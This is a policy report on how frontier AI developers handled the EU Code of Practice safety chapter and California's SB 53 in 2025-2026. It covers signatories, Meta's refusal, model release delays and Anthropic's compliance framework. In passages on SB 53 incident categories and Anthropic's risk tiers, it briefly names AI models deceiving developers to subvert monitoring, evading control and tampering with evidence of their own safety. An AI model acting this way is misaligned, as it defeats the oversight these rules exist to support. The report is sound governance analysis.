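# How AI developers complied with the first frontier safety reporting rules, 2025 to 2026

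## What the EU Code and California's SB 53 require developers to report

Frontier AI safety reporting rules require the companies that build the most capable AI models to document how they assess and manage severe risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. For several years, companies wrote such documents only if they chose to. Two sets of rules have since given these documents legal weight. One is the safety chapter of the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code), which the European Commission published on 10 July 2025. The other is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026.

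Both regimes require two kinds of document. The first is a framework for the whole company, which describes how it tests its models for dangerous capabilities, which results trigger stronger safeguards, and who is responsible. The second covers a single model. In Europe this is the Model Report, which the developer gives to the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises general-purpose AI models. In California it is the transparency report, which the developer publishes when it deploys the model, often inside a system card (the public report that companies issue with new models). The California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (OES) also receives some documents in confidence.

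SB 53 is a statute that binds every developer that meets its criteria. The Code is voluntary, but the EU AI Act applies whether or not a company signs the Code. Companies that sign, called signatories, use the Code to show that they comply with the Act.

| | SB 53 (California) | Safety chapter of the Code (EU) |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Binding statute | Voluntary way to show compliance with Article 55 of the AI Act |
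| Who must comply | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; most duties apply only if group revenue exceeds $500 million a year | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk, which the Act presumes above 10^25 operations |
| Risks | Catastrophic risk: more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from one incident | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; other systemic risks that the developer identifies |
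| Framework | On the company's website, covering ten topics | To the AI Office, unredacted, within five business days of internal approval |
| Changes to the framework | Yearly review; 30 days to publish and justify a material change | Assessment at least every 12 months; a changelog with each update |
| Report on each model | Transparency report, public before or at deployment | Model Report, to the AI Office by market release, or up to 15 business days later in some cases |
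| Continuing reports | Summaries of risk from internal use, to OES every three months or on another reasonable schedule | Updated Model Report at least every six months for the most capable models, with exceptions |
| Incident reports | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm |
| What the public sees | Framework and transparency report, with redactions | Summaries, where necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk |
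| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaching the AI Act |

### SB 53

SB 53 is the milder successor to SB 1047, which the California legislature passed in 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). After the veto, Newsom convened an expert working group, and the new bill was meant to turn its recommendations into law. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators, describes the bill as "a very light-touch approach" centred on transparency. Late amendments made it lighter by dropping a requirement for independent audits from 2030, cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and raising the revenue threshold from $100 million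 to $500 million. They also removed risk assessments of internally used models from the public documents.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a broadly capable model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Anyone who has trained such a model, or has started to, is a frontier developer. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Most of the duties, and all of the civil penalties, apply only to large frontier developers. Other frontier developers must still publish a basic transparency report, report incidents and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk. From 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend changes to the definitions every year, taking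 into account that outsiders cannot always tell which companies meet them.

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model doing at least one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evading the control of its developer or user; or acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage. The definition also excludes risks from information already publicly available in much the same form from sources other than AI models.

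A large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework that describes its approach to ten matters:

- using national and international standards and industry best practice;
- setting thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and assessing models against them;
- applying mitigations on the basis of those assessments;
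- reviewing the assessments and mitigations when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company;
- using third parties to assess risks and the effectiveness of mitigations;
- updating the framework, and deciding when a modified model needs a new transparency report;
- protecting unreleased model weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained model, from theft or tampering;
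- identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
- governing the company internally so that staff carry out these processes;
- managing catastrophic risk from the company's own use of its models, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight.

The Act lists the topics a framework must address but lets the developer decide how to address them. For example, a developer must describe its approach to using outside assessors, but the Act does not require it to hire any. The developer must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material modification, it must publish the new version and a justification for the change within 30 days. The Act does not define "material", so the developer makes the first judgment about which changes it must justify.

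The transparency report is due before or when the developer deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. Every frontier developer must include its website, a way for people to contact it, the model's release date, the languages it supports, the kinds of output it produces, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. Large frontier developers must also summarize the catastrophic risk assessments they carried out under their frameworks, the results, the extent to which third-party evaluators took part, and the other steps they took to fulfil the framework for that model. A system card that contains all this satisfies the requirement.

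Under SB 53, deploying a model means making it available to a third party, excluding access mainly for developing or evaluating the model. A model used only by the company's own staff therefore needs no transparency report, however capable it is. However, large frontier developers must send OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they set and send to OES in writing. These summaries are exempt from California's public records law.

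OES also receives reports of critical safety incidents, which frontier developers must file within 15 days of discovering them. The term covers four situations:

- someone gains access to a model's weights without authorisation, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury;
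- a model deceives its developer in order to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring out such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can also report incidents to OES.

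A developer may redact its published documents when necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. It must also keep the unredacted information for five years, but does not have to file it with the state.

The Act also bans all frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. For large developers, the ban also covers statements about whether they implement and comply with their frameworks. A company has a defence if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable under the circumstances.

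To comply with SB 53, a company must publish the required document, make sure it is complete, and do what it says. A large frontier developer faces a penalty if it fails to publish or transmit a compliant document, makes a prohibited false statement, fails to report an incident, or fails to comply with its own framework. The penalty depends on the severity of the violation and can reach $1 million for each one. Only the state Attorney General can sue for the penalty. A campaign group that finds a breach can complain publicly or write to the Attorney General.

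Outsiders will find the last of the three questions hardest to answer, since the evidence is usually inside the company. The Act partly addresses this by protecting employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a violation of the Act or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. A large frontier developer must also give these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel and send anyone who uses it a monthly update on the investigation. The protection does not cover contractors, whom legislators removed from the bill along with the audits.

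### The safety chapter

Article 55 of the EU AI Act applies to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale risks specific to the most capable models. These providers must evaluate their models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and ensure adequate cybersecurity. The article states these duties in general terms, and the Code's safety chapter turns them into ten commitments, each with detailed measures.

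The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the Californian figure. The independent experts who led the drafting of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* wrote in an accompanying statement that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would fall under these duties. They warned that the threshold could soon cover models well behind the frontier, and urged the Commission to update it.

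Signing the Code makes it somewhat easier for a company to demonstrate compliance. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) says that the Commission and the AI Board, a body of member state representatives, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to do so. For signatories, the Commission will focus on whether they adhere to the Code. Providers that do not sign must prove compliance by other means, such as an analysis of the gaps between their own measures and the Code's, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ* (2025). They may also face more requests for information and for access to their models. Signatories can withdraw at any time. Signing does not legally establish compliance, since the recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, state that such codes "do not grant a presumption of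 conformity".

The signatory's framework must contain risk tiers for at least four specified risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or accidents; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. A risk tier is a level of model capability that calls for further assessment or safeguards. The tiers must be measurable, and each risk needs at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. The framework must also set out the safeguards for each tier, when the company expects its models to pass the highest tier reached so far, when during development it will run lighter tests, and how it divides responsibility internally. The signatory must approve the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission of a model with systemic risk, and at least two weeks before that model goes on the market.

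Before release, the signatory must identify the systemic risks, starting with the four specified ones and adding any others found through a structured search, such as risks to public health or fundamental rights. For each risk, it gathers evidence, tests the model, works out how harm could occur, and estimates how probable and severe that harm would be. It then compares the results with its tiers or other acceptance criteria, leaving a safety margin because tests may not reveal everything the model can do and safeguards may be weaker than they looked. If the risks are acceptable, the company may go ahead. Otherwise, it must add safeguards, hold back or restrict the model as necessary, and repeat the assessment.

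The Model Report records this work. Its contents include:

- a description of the model, how the company developed it and how people are expected to use it, along with its system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before a conversation);
- a detailed justification of why the risks are acceptable, and the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold;
- the results of all relevant evaluations, with at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each;
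- the safety and security measures in place, and the limitations of the safety measures;
- any available reports from independent external evaluators, or a justification for not using any;
- an outline of how the company intends to develop the model over the next six months.

A signatory must give the AI Office access to the report by the time the model goes on the market, and may redact only what national security law requires. It can take up to 15 more business days if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith and it promptly supplies an interim version with its reasons for proceeding. It must update the report when something materially undermines those reasons, such as a serious incident or a new capability. For its most capable models, it must update the report at least every six months unless, for instance, the model has not changed or a stronger one will replace it within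 a month.

Deadlines for incident reports depend on the harm. A signatory has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment or for an infringement of fundamental rights. These periods start when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement. The company must then report again at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and submit a final report no more than 60 days after that.

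The chapter ends by requiring signatories to publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports, but only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". They may leave out sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards. A model needs no public summary if it qualifies as similarly safe to, or safer than, an accepted reference model. The chapter does not specify who decides when publication is necessary, so in practice the signatory makes the first decision.

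Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The 3% figure applies above €500 million in turnover, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. The Commission can also demand information, obtain access to a model for testing, and require a provider to mitigate risks or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Code is voluntary, so any fine would be for breaching the AI Act. A signatory that skips one of the Code's steps would have to prove its compliance with the Act in another, harder way.

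### Publishing and filing

Developers report to different readers under the two regimes. If a company tests a new model for its ability to help with biological weapons, SB 53 requires it to publish a summary of the assessment and the result when it deploys the model, though the level of detail is largely up to the company. OES receives nothing about the test unless the test is also part of an assessment of internal use. Under the Code, the company sends the AI Office the full results with samples and might publish nothing.

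Anyone can check whether a company has published the framework or transparency report that California requires, and can compare it with the statutory list, but only the AI Office can do the same for a Model Report. However, readers of a public summary often cannot judge how good the testing was, while the AI Office has the material to do so and can ask for more.

The Code and SB 53 also differ in how much they prescribe. The Assembly committee observed that SB 53 "does not prescribe any particular standards" for the disclosures. A developer chooses its own thresholds, tests and safeguards, and is liable under the Act if it departs from them. This gives companies a reason to write vaguely, because the Attorney General can more easily prove that a company broke a precise promise than a vague one. The 30-day rule is only a partial check, because a company can still weaken a commitment as long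 as it publicly explains the change.

The Code gives developers less choice. A signatory must define measurable risk tiers, estimate risk, look for outside evaluators and follow the Code's sequence of steps before release. At least once a year, it must also assess whether it has followed its own framework and record any departures and the reasons for them. But the company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, and many of the measures require only what is "appropriate". How strict the Code is in practice will depend a good deal on how hard the AI Office presses signatories to justify those choices.

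The EU Code and SB 53 also differ in which events developers must report. If a Code signatory's model weights were stolen, it would have five days to report the breach to the AI Office, even if nobody was hurt. Under SB 53, the theft alone would not be a critical safety incident, because legislators narrowed several categories to cases of actual harm. SB 53 also has no separate category for harmful manipulation, one of the four risks the Code specifies.

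One framework can still serve both regimes. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a template from a research organisation that evaluates AI models, draws mainly on the Code's safety chapter and secondarily on SB 53. A company that uses a single document for both must publish it for California, so the public may learn more about the company's European compliance than the Code alone would require.

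### Timeline

- **10 July 2025:** the Commission publishes the Code.
- **2 August 2025:** the AI Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models, including Article 55, begin to apply.
- **29 September 2025:** Newsom signs SB 53.
- **1 January 2026:** SB 53 takes effect.
- **27 July 2026:** Regulation 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, enters into force and amends the AI Act.
- **2 August 2026:** the Commission's enforcement powers over providers of general-purpose models begin.
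- **1 January 2027:** California's Department of Technology owes its first recommendations on the definitions by this date, and OES and the Attorney General begin yearly reports with anonymised information on incidents and whistleblower reports.
- **2 August 2027:** models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 must comply with the AI Act.

Between August 2025 and August 2026, European providers had legal duties that the Commission could not yet enforce. During that year, the AI Office held what the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* (2026) calls "technical compliance dialogues". It intends to keep using these dialogues first and hold its formal powers in reserve.

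The Digital Omnibus postponed several parts of the AI Act, but enforcement against model providers still began on 2 August 2026, as planned, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). *Article 113, EU AI Act* (2024) had set that day as the general date of application. Point (b) of the article brought the chapter on general-purpose models forward by a year, except for Article 101, which contains the fines for their providers and so kept the general date. The Omnibus replaced points (a) and (c) and added a point (d), but left point (b) and the general date unchanged. The delays concern high-risk AI systems, such as those in regulated products, whose rules now start in December 2027 or August 2028. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* (2026) also concludes that the Omnibus does not suspend or defer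 the duties for general-purpose models.

The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that older models have more time to comply. The safety chapter's drafters named OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of models with systemic risk. All three were on the market before August 2025, so their providers have until 2 August 2027 to make them comply.

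## Who signed the EU Code's safety chapter and who refused

Seven developers of frontier models have signed the Code's safety chapter: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. xAI signed only that chapter, while the other six signed the whole Code, which also has chapters on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign any part of the Code, and no large Chinese developer has signed. The table follows the European Commission's list as it stood in September 2026.

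| Developer | Safety chapter | Transparency and copyright chapters | How it can show compliance with the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI | Signed | Signed | By following the Code |
| xAI | Signed | Not signed | By following the Code on safety, and by other means on transparency and copyright |
| Meta | Refused | Refused | By other means |
| Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek | Not signed | Not signed | By other means, for any models the Act covers |

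When the first list of signatories appeared in August 2025, TechInformed pointed out that it included no Chinese companies, and the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* names Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek among the companies that have not signed. Signing has no deadline, so a company's absence does not show whether it considered the Code and rejected it. Not signing also does not exempt a company from the law. Stan (2026) notes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission's enforcement powers cover any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever its headquarters. A Chinese developer that puts a model with systemic risk on the EU market has the same duties under Article 55 as Google.

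### How the list has changed

The Commission published its first list of signatories on 1 August 2025, with 26 names and a separate note about xAI. The list had grown slightly by spring 2026 but had shrunk by August 2026.

| Date of list | Names, not counting xAI | Added since the previous list | Removed since the previous list |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 26 | | |
| Spring 2026 | 28 | Black Forest Labs, LINAGORA, re-inventa | Re-AuditIA |
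| 1 August 2026 | 21 | AI Studio Delta | Accexible, AI Alignment Solutions, Cyber Institute, Euc Inovação Portugal, Humane Technology, Lawise, re-inventa, Virtuo Turing |
| September 2026 | 21 | None | None |

The European Commission does not explain the removals in its note beside the list, where it says only that it adds names as it confirms signatures. The eight firms may have withdrawn before enforcement began on 2 August 2026, or the Commission may have removed firms that do not develop general-purpose models, since only current or potential future providers of such models can sign.

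None of the eight was a frontier developer. All seven developers that had signed the safety chapter by August 2025 were still on the list a year later, so the drop from 28 names to 21 did not reduce the chapter's coverage of the most capable models.

Many signatories build no model with systemic risk, so the length of the list shows little about how widely the safety chapter applies. These signatories include Fastweb, an Italian telecoms company, and ServiceNow, which sells business software. The European Commission describes the chapter as relevant only to a "small number of providers". A company with no such model, and no plans for one, may still sign the chapter voluntarily, but the Commission expects it to specify which of its models the chapter will cover. The public list does not show which of the smaller firms have done this.

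### Meta's refusal

Meta announced on 18 July 2025 that it would not sign the Code, eight days after the Commission published it. "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI," said Joel Kaplan, the company's chief global affairs officer, in a statement Kroet reported the same day in *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*. Kaplan objected that the Code "introduces a number of legal uncertainties for model developers" and contains "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act".

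Kaplan also sided with European businesses that had asked for more time to comply. ASML, which makes chipmaking machines, and Airbus were among the companies that wanted a two-year delay to the Act, according to The Brussels Times' *Meta will not sign EU AI code of conduct*. Kaplan argued that over-reach would "throttle the development and deployment of frontier AI models in Europe" and hold back European companies that build products on those models.

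Kaplan did not name the measures that Meta thought excessive, which makes the objection hard to test. It has some basis, because the safety chapter is much more specific than the Act. Article 55 does not mention, for example, the evaluation samples or the six-month development outline that the chapter calls for in a Model Report. Meta could call these new obligations, and the Commission could answer that a general duty to assess risk has to involve some particular steps. *The European Union's AI code of practice* (Marcelin and Apraxine, 2025), a briefing for members of the European Parliament, reports that some industry representatives also thought the Code went beyond the Act, while others welcomed the final version as an improvement on earlier drafts.

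The claim about legal uncertainty is a weaker reason not to sign. A signatory knows what the AI Office will check, while a company that refuses has to devise its own way of complying and persuade the AI Office that it is good enough. Signing still leaves some uncertainty, because it creates no presumption of conformity with the Act.

Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier replied that the Code was a "voluntary tool, but a solid benchmark", AI News reported. He added that a provider that did not sign would have to demonstrate "other means of compliance" and "may be exposed to more regulatory scrutiny", as Engadget's *Meta says it won't sign the EU's AI code of practice* also reported.

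Despite its refusal, Meta has signed another code under the AI Act. By November 2026 it was one of 266 signatories to the code on marking and labelling AI-generated content, according to the European Commission. Meta also publishes a safety framework for California under SB 53.

### xAI's partial signature

xAI said on 31 July 2025 that it would sign the safety chapter only. The Commission had confirmed two weeks earlier that companies could choose among the chapters, as Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI model providers told they can opt out*, reported. A company that leaves out a chapter cannot use the Code to show that it complies with the corresponding part of the Act.

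xAI said in its statement that it "supports AI safety" but that other parts of the Act and the Code were "profoundly detrimental to innovation". Shah reports in *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* that the company called the copyright provisions "over-reach". Among other things, the copyright chapter commits signatories to respect machine-readable instructions from website owners who do not want their work used for training.

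Meta and xAI both complained of over-reach, but Meta rejected the whole Code, while xAI signed the safety chapter and rejected the other two. The safety chapter covers severe risks and applies only to developers of the most advanced models, whereas the other two apply to every provider of a general-purpose model. Because xAI signed the safety chapter, the AI Office can hold xAI's framework and Model Reports to the same measures as Google's.

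### The case for signing

Google announced on 30 July 2025, in *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice*, that it would sign, though it shared some of the concerns of the companies that had held back. It hoped the Code "as applied" would give Europeans access to good AI tools as they became available, and estimated that AI could benefit the European economy by €1.4 trillion a year, or 8%, by 2034. Google thought the final version was better than earlier ones, but feared that departures from EU copyright law, steps that delay approvals, and requirements that expose trade secrets could still slow AI in Europe.

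The first of these concerns is close to xAI's. The other two could apply to the safety chapter, which requires a risk assessment before release and a detailed Model Report. Google chose to pursue these concerns as a signatory, by working with the AI Office to keep the Code "proportionate".

Anthropic was more enthusiastic. When it announced that it intended to sign, it argued that frontier developers should have to document how they identify, assess and mitigate risks, and that the Code would set a baseline for this across the industry. It said the frameworks the Code requires would build on its own Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary document first published nearly two years earlier. A company that already has such a policy has less new work to do than one without, and gains more from a rule that makes its competitors write one too.

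Anthropic also argued for flexibility. It had revised its policy several times as it learned from using it, for example to clarify which attackers one of its security standards was meant to cover. It said that methods for assessing the risks in the Code were still developing and that different risks needed different methods. It wanted industry bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum to help establish common practices, and the Code to adapt as those practices changed. Flexibility lets better methods replace worse ones, but the AI Office must then judge whether a particular revision strengthens or weakens safety.

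The other large signatories gave shorter explanations or none. OpenAI saw the Code as a practical way to meet EU rules and expand in the region, according to The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said beforehand that the company would probably sign, as Shah reported.

### What signing changes in practice

Signing mainly changes how a company proves that it complies. A company that has not signed must make its own case to the AI Office, for instance through a gap analysis. The European Commission says the AI Office will know less about how such a company complies and will typically ask for more detail, including about changes to the company's models throughout their lifecycle. The Commission can fine a provider simply for refusing to supply information, as Stan points out.

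The European Commission accepted that signatories might need time to implement every measure, particularly the cybersecurity ones. It said it would not necessarily treat an early shortfall as a broken commitment, but would assume good faith and help the company follow the Code. A Signatory Taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, also lets signatories discuss how to apply the Code. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that signatories were expected to face smaller fines and less scrutiny.

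These advantages put some pressure on companies to sign. According to Bertuzzi, the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. Meta's refusal shows that a large American developer could decline, but the AI Office may still use the Code to judge companies that do. On 24 August 2026 the AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, infers from them in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office expects a provider either to have signed the Code or to be "complying with its three chapters another way". Mätzler adds that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55.

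Meta's Llama 4 appears to fall under Article 55. AI News cites an estimate that Meta used 5 × 10^25 operations to train it, five times the level at which the Act presumes systemic risk. Llama 4 came out before August 2025, and any version already on the EU market by then has until August 2027 to comply. Newer Meta models above the threshold have no grace period.

The Code's status could also change. Marcelin and Apraxine explain that the European Commission can give it "general validity" across the EU through an implementing act, a type of secondary legislation, unless a qualified majority of member states' representatives objects. They also expect harmonised technical standards to supplement the Code within a few years. The Commission plans to review the Code at least every two years and will invite signatories to sign any updated version, so signing the current text does not commit a company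 to the next one.

### Delayed and withheld models

A developer can also respond to European rules by releasing a model late in the EU, or not at all. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, published in June 2026 by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, looked for such cases. It covered 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026, and compared their availability in the EU and the UK with that in the United States. It used public sources to judge the most likely cause of each delay.

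They found that companies delayed or withheld 11% of releases in the EU and 7% in the UK. Meta had the highest rates, at about 26% and 15%. Few of the delays kept Europeans from the best model available at the time. The only such case in the EU was Claude 3 Opus, whose web app arrived 71 days late, although developers could use the model through Anthropic's API from the start.

The researchers tentatively attribute 56 of the 68 delays and non-releases in their data mainly to regulation. Nine others had different main causes, such as a shortage of computing power or limited language support. The main regulatory barrier was data protection law, especially the rules on training models with personal data. Models that handle images, audio or live video seemed to face greater barriers than text models. The EU and the UK have similar data protection laws, and GovAI attributes the EU's higher rate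 of delays and non-releases to more aggressive enforcement and slower clarification of how those laws apply to language models.

GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any delays. However, its data could not show much about this, because the Act's duties for general-purpose models applied for only the last ten months of the period studied and the Commission could not enforce them until after that period. The study also cannot show whether signing the Code makes a difference. Meta was the only one of the four companies that refused to sign, but its high rate covers eight years, almost all before the Code existed.

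The most recent data show little sign that the Code kept models out of Europe. Delays became less common over time, and for the first five months of 2026 the researchers found no publicly released model that a company had delayed or withheld in the EU or the UK. All four companies had duties under the Act in those months, and three were signatories. Companies could not yet be fined, so this is weak evidence of how they will behave now that they can be.

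Markeviciute (2026) reported in *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* that John Lidiard, one of the study's researchers, still wants policymakers to weigh the risk of delays when they design and apply AI rules. But GovAI suggests that American national security policy may now be a greater barrier than European regulation. Developers had begun to offer some models, such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos, only to selected organisations, and US export controls led Anthropic to temporarily withdraw both Mythos and the widely available Claude Fable.

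## Anthropic's compliance framework and its separate voluntary policy

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework (FCF) on 19 December 2025, 13 days before SB 53 took effect. It was the first major developer to explain how it would comply, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). The FCF describes how the company meets SB 53 and other legal requirements. Anthropic also kept its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), first published in September 2023, as a separate voluntary policy, so the legal weight of an Anthropic safety promise depends on which document contains it.

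### What the compliance framework covers

When Anthropic announced the FCF, it listed three groups of risk: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; and AI sabotage and loss of control. In July 2026 Anthropic added harmful manipulation to its description of the framework. SB 53 has no such category, but the Code's safety chapter does, which suggests that Anthropic also uses the FCF for Europe.

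The FCF sorts model capabilities in each group into tiers. Anthropic's public summaries mention the tiers without defining them. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) reproduces the FCF's changelog, which shows that Tier 2 for sabotage and loss of control concerns automated research and development, and that the FCF also has a threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons.

The RSP has thresholds for the same two capabilities. Under version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a model met the research threshold if it could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". It met the weapons threshold if it could significantly help, for example, a moderately resourced team with expert backing to make weapons far more damaging than COVID-19. Anthropic has since revised both definitions, and in July 2026 it changed the FCF's research tier to match the RSP.

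Anthropic singles out AI research because faster progress in it could quickly bring on all the other threats. By then, AI systems might also do much of the work behind risk assessments, and a deceptive system could tamper with the evidence about its own safety.

Anthropic's summaries say only that the FCF explains the company's approach to mitigations. The RSP is more specific. For models that could help people with basic technical training make known types of chemical or biological weapons, it promises classifiers that block dangerous exchanges, controls on which users can bypass them, rewards for people who find weaknesses, and continued testing by Anthropic's own staff.

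The FCF's security section covers the protection of model weights. In a passage Zhu quotes from the July 2026 version, Anthropic describes its security controls as "regularly tested and independently reviewed" and mentions penetration tests, vulnerability reporting programmes, third-party risk assessments, and exercises in which staff rehearse responding to an incident. The FCF also covers the response to safety incidents.

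### Why Anthropic kept two documents

Anthropic said in December 2025 that the RSP would describe what it believed best practice should be, "even when that goes beyond or otherwise differs from current regulatory requirements". In version 3.0 of the RSP, it added that it wanted to keep the policy focused on the most important measures against the worst risks, and would deal with other legal duties in separate documents.

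The two documents also define "catastrophic risk" differently. In the RSP, Anthropic uses the term for harms such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems, which are much larger than the harms it covers in SB 53. A single document would have needed both definitions.

These are sensible practical reasons, but the split also helps Anthropic legally, because the company can set ambitious goals in the RSP without risking a fine for missing them. OpenAI later made a similar split with its own Frontier Governance Framework.

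### Which promises SB 53 makes enforceable

When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it said developers would have to "be publicly accountable for the commitments made in their frameworks or face monetary penalties". For Anthropic, those commitments are in the FCF. If the company stopped testing its security controls while the FCF still promised regular tests, the California Attorney General could seek a penalty, but would first have to show what "regularly" requires. The FCF's passage on testing gives no interval.

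It is still unclear how precise a framework has to be. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, lists the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California faces as it implements SB 53. It is also unclear whether the Attorney General could enforce the FCF's tiers for harmful manipulation, since the law does not require them.

SB 53 requires Anthropic to follow the promises in its FCF, but Anthropic can change or remove them as long as the FCF still covers the required topics and Anthropic publicly justifies any material change.

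Anthropic can break or delete a promise that appears only in the RSP without breaching its SB 53 framework, the FCF. However, SB 53's ban on false statements about catastrophic risk applies wherever a developer makes them, including in the RSP. For example, Anthropic might violate SB 53 if it wrote in a voluntary report that it monitored its internal models for sabotage when it knew that it did not. It could openly end such monitoring without violating SB 53, unless the FCF also promised it.

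SB 53 protects safety staff who report a broken promise in the FCF, but a broken promise in the RSP is not enough by itself to qualify them for that protection. Anthropic partly fills this gap with its own policy, which prohibits retaliation for reporting breaches of the RSP. In March 2026, it published an updated version of the policy that gives staff more ways to report and lets them ask informally about a possible violation.

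### What changed in version 3.0 of the voluntary policy

Anthropic rewrote the RSP less than two months after SB 53 took effect. Version 3.0, effective 24 February 2026, removed or softened several major commitments. The table draws on analyses by Zhu and by Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a GovAI article.

| Subject | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
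| Pausing | Pause if the required safeguards are not ready, with an exception if competitors lack similar safeguards | Delay development in some cases where Anthropic has a clear lead |
| Protecting weights from theft by states | Required at a future capability level | Recommended for the whole industry |
| Automated AI research | Two thresholds; at the lower one, Anthropic must show how it has made misalignment risks acceptable | One higher threshold; a similar argument is recommended for the whole industry |
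| Capabilities that may need stronger safeguards | Anthropic keeps a list | No list |
| Security audits | Plans for independent validation, sample audits and tests by expert attackers | Left to the FCF, in a shorter passage |
| Risk categories | Include radiological and nuclear weapons, with cyber operations under assessment | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage, and automated research |

Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, including those against known types of chemical and biological weapon. It weakened mainly its promises about more capable future models.

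One of those promises was close to taking effect. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower threshold for automated research, but that it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule this out with confidence. Two weeks later, Anthropic removed the threshold in version 3.0. By then it had published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, so the public still got some of the analysis that the old rule would have required.

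Zhu compared the two versions commitment by commitment and found 86 material changes: 56 weakened, removed or relocated a commitment, four strengthened one, and 26 were additions. Claude models helped code the changes and ran the reliability checks, and no person other than Zhu coded them independently. The count also gives a minor procedural change the same weight as the end of the pause commitment, so it is better evidence of the general direction of the changes than of how much safety Anthropic gave up.

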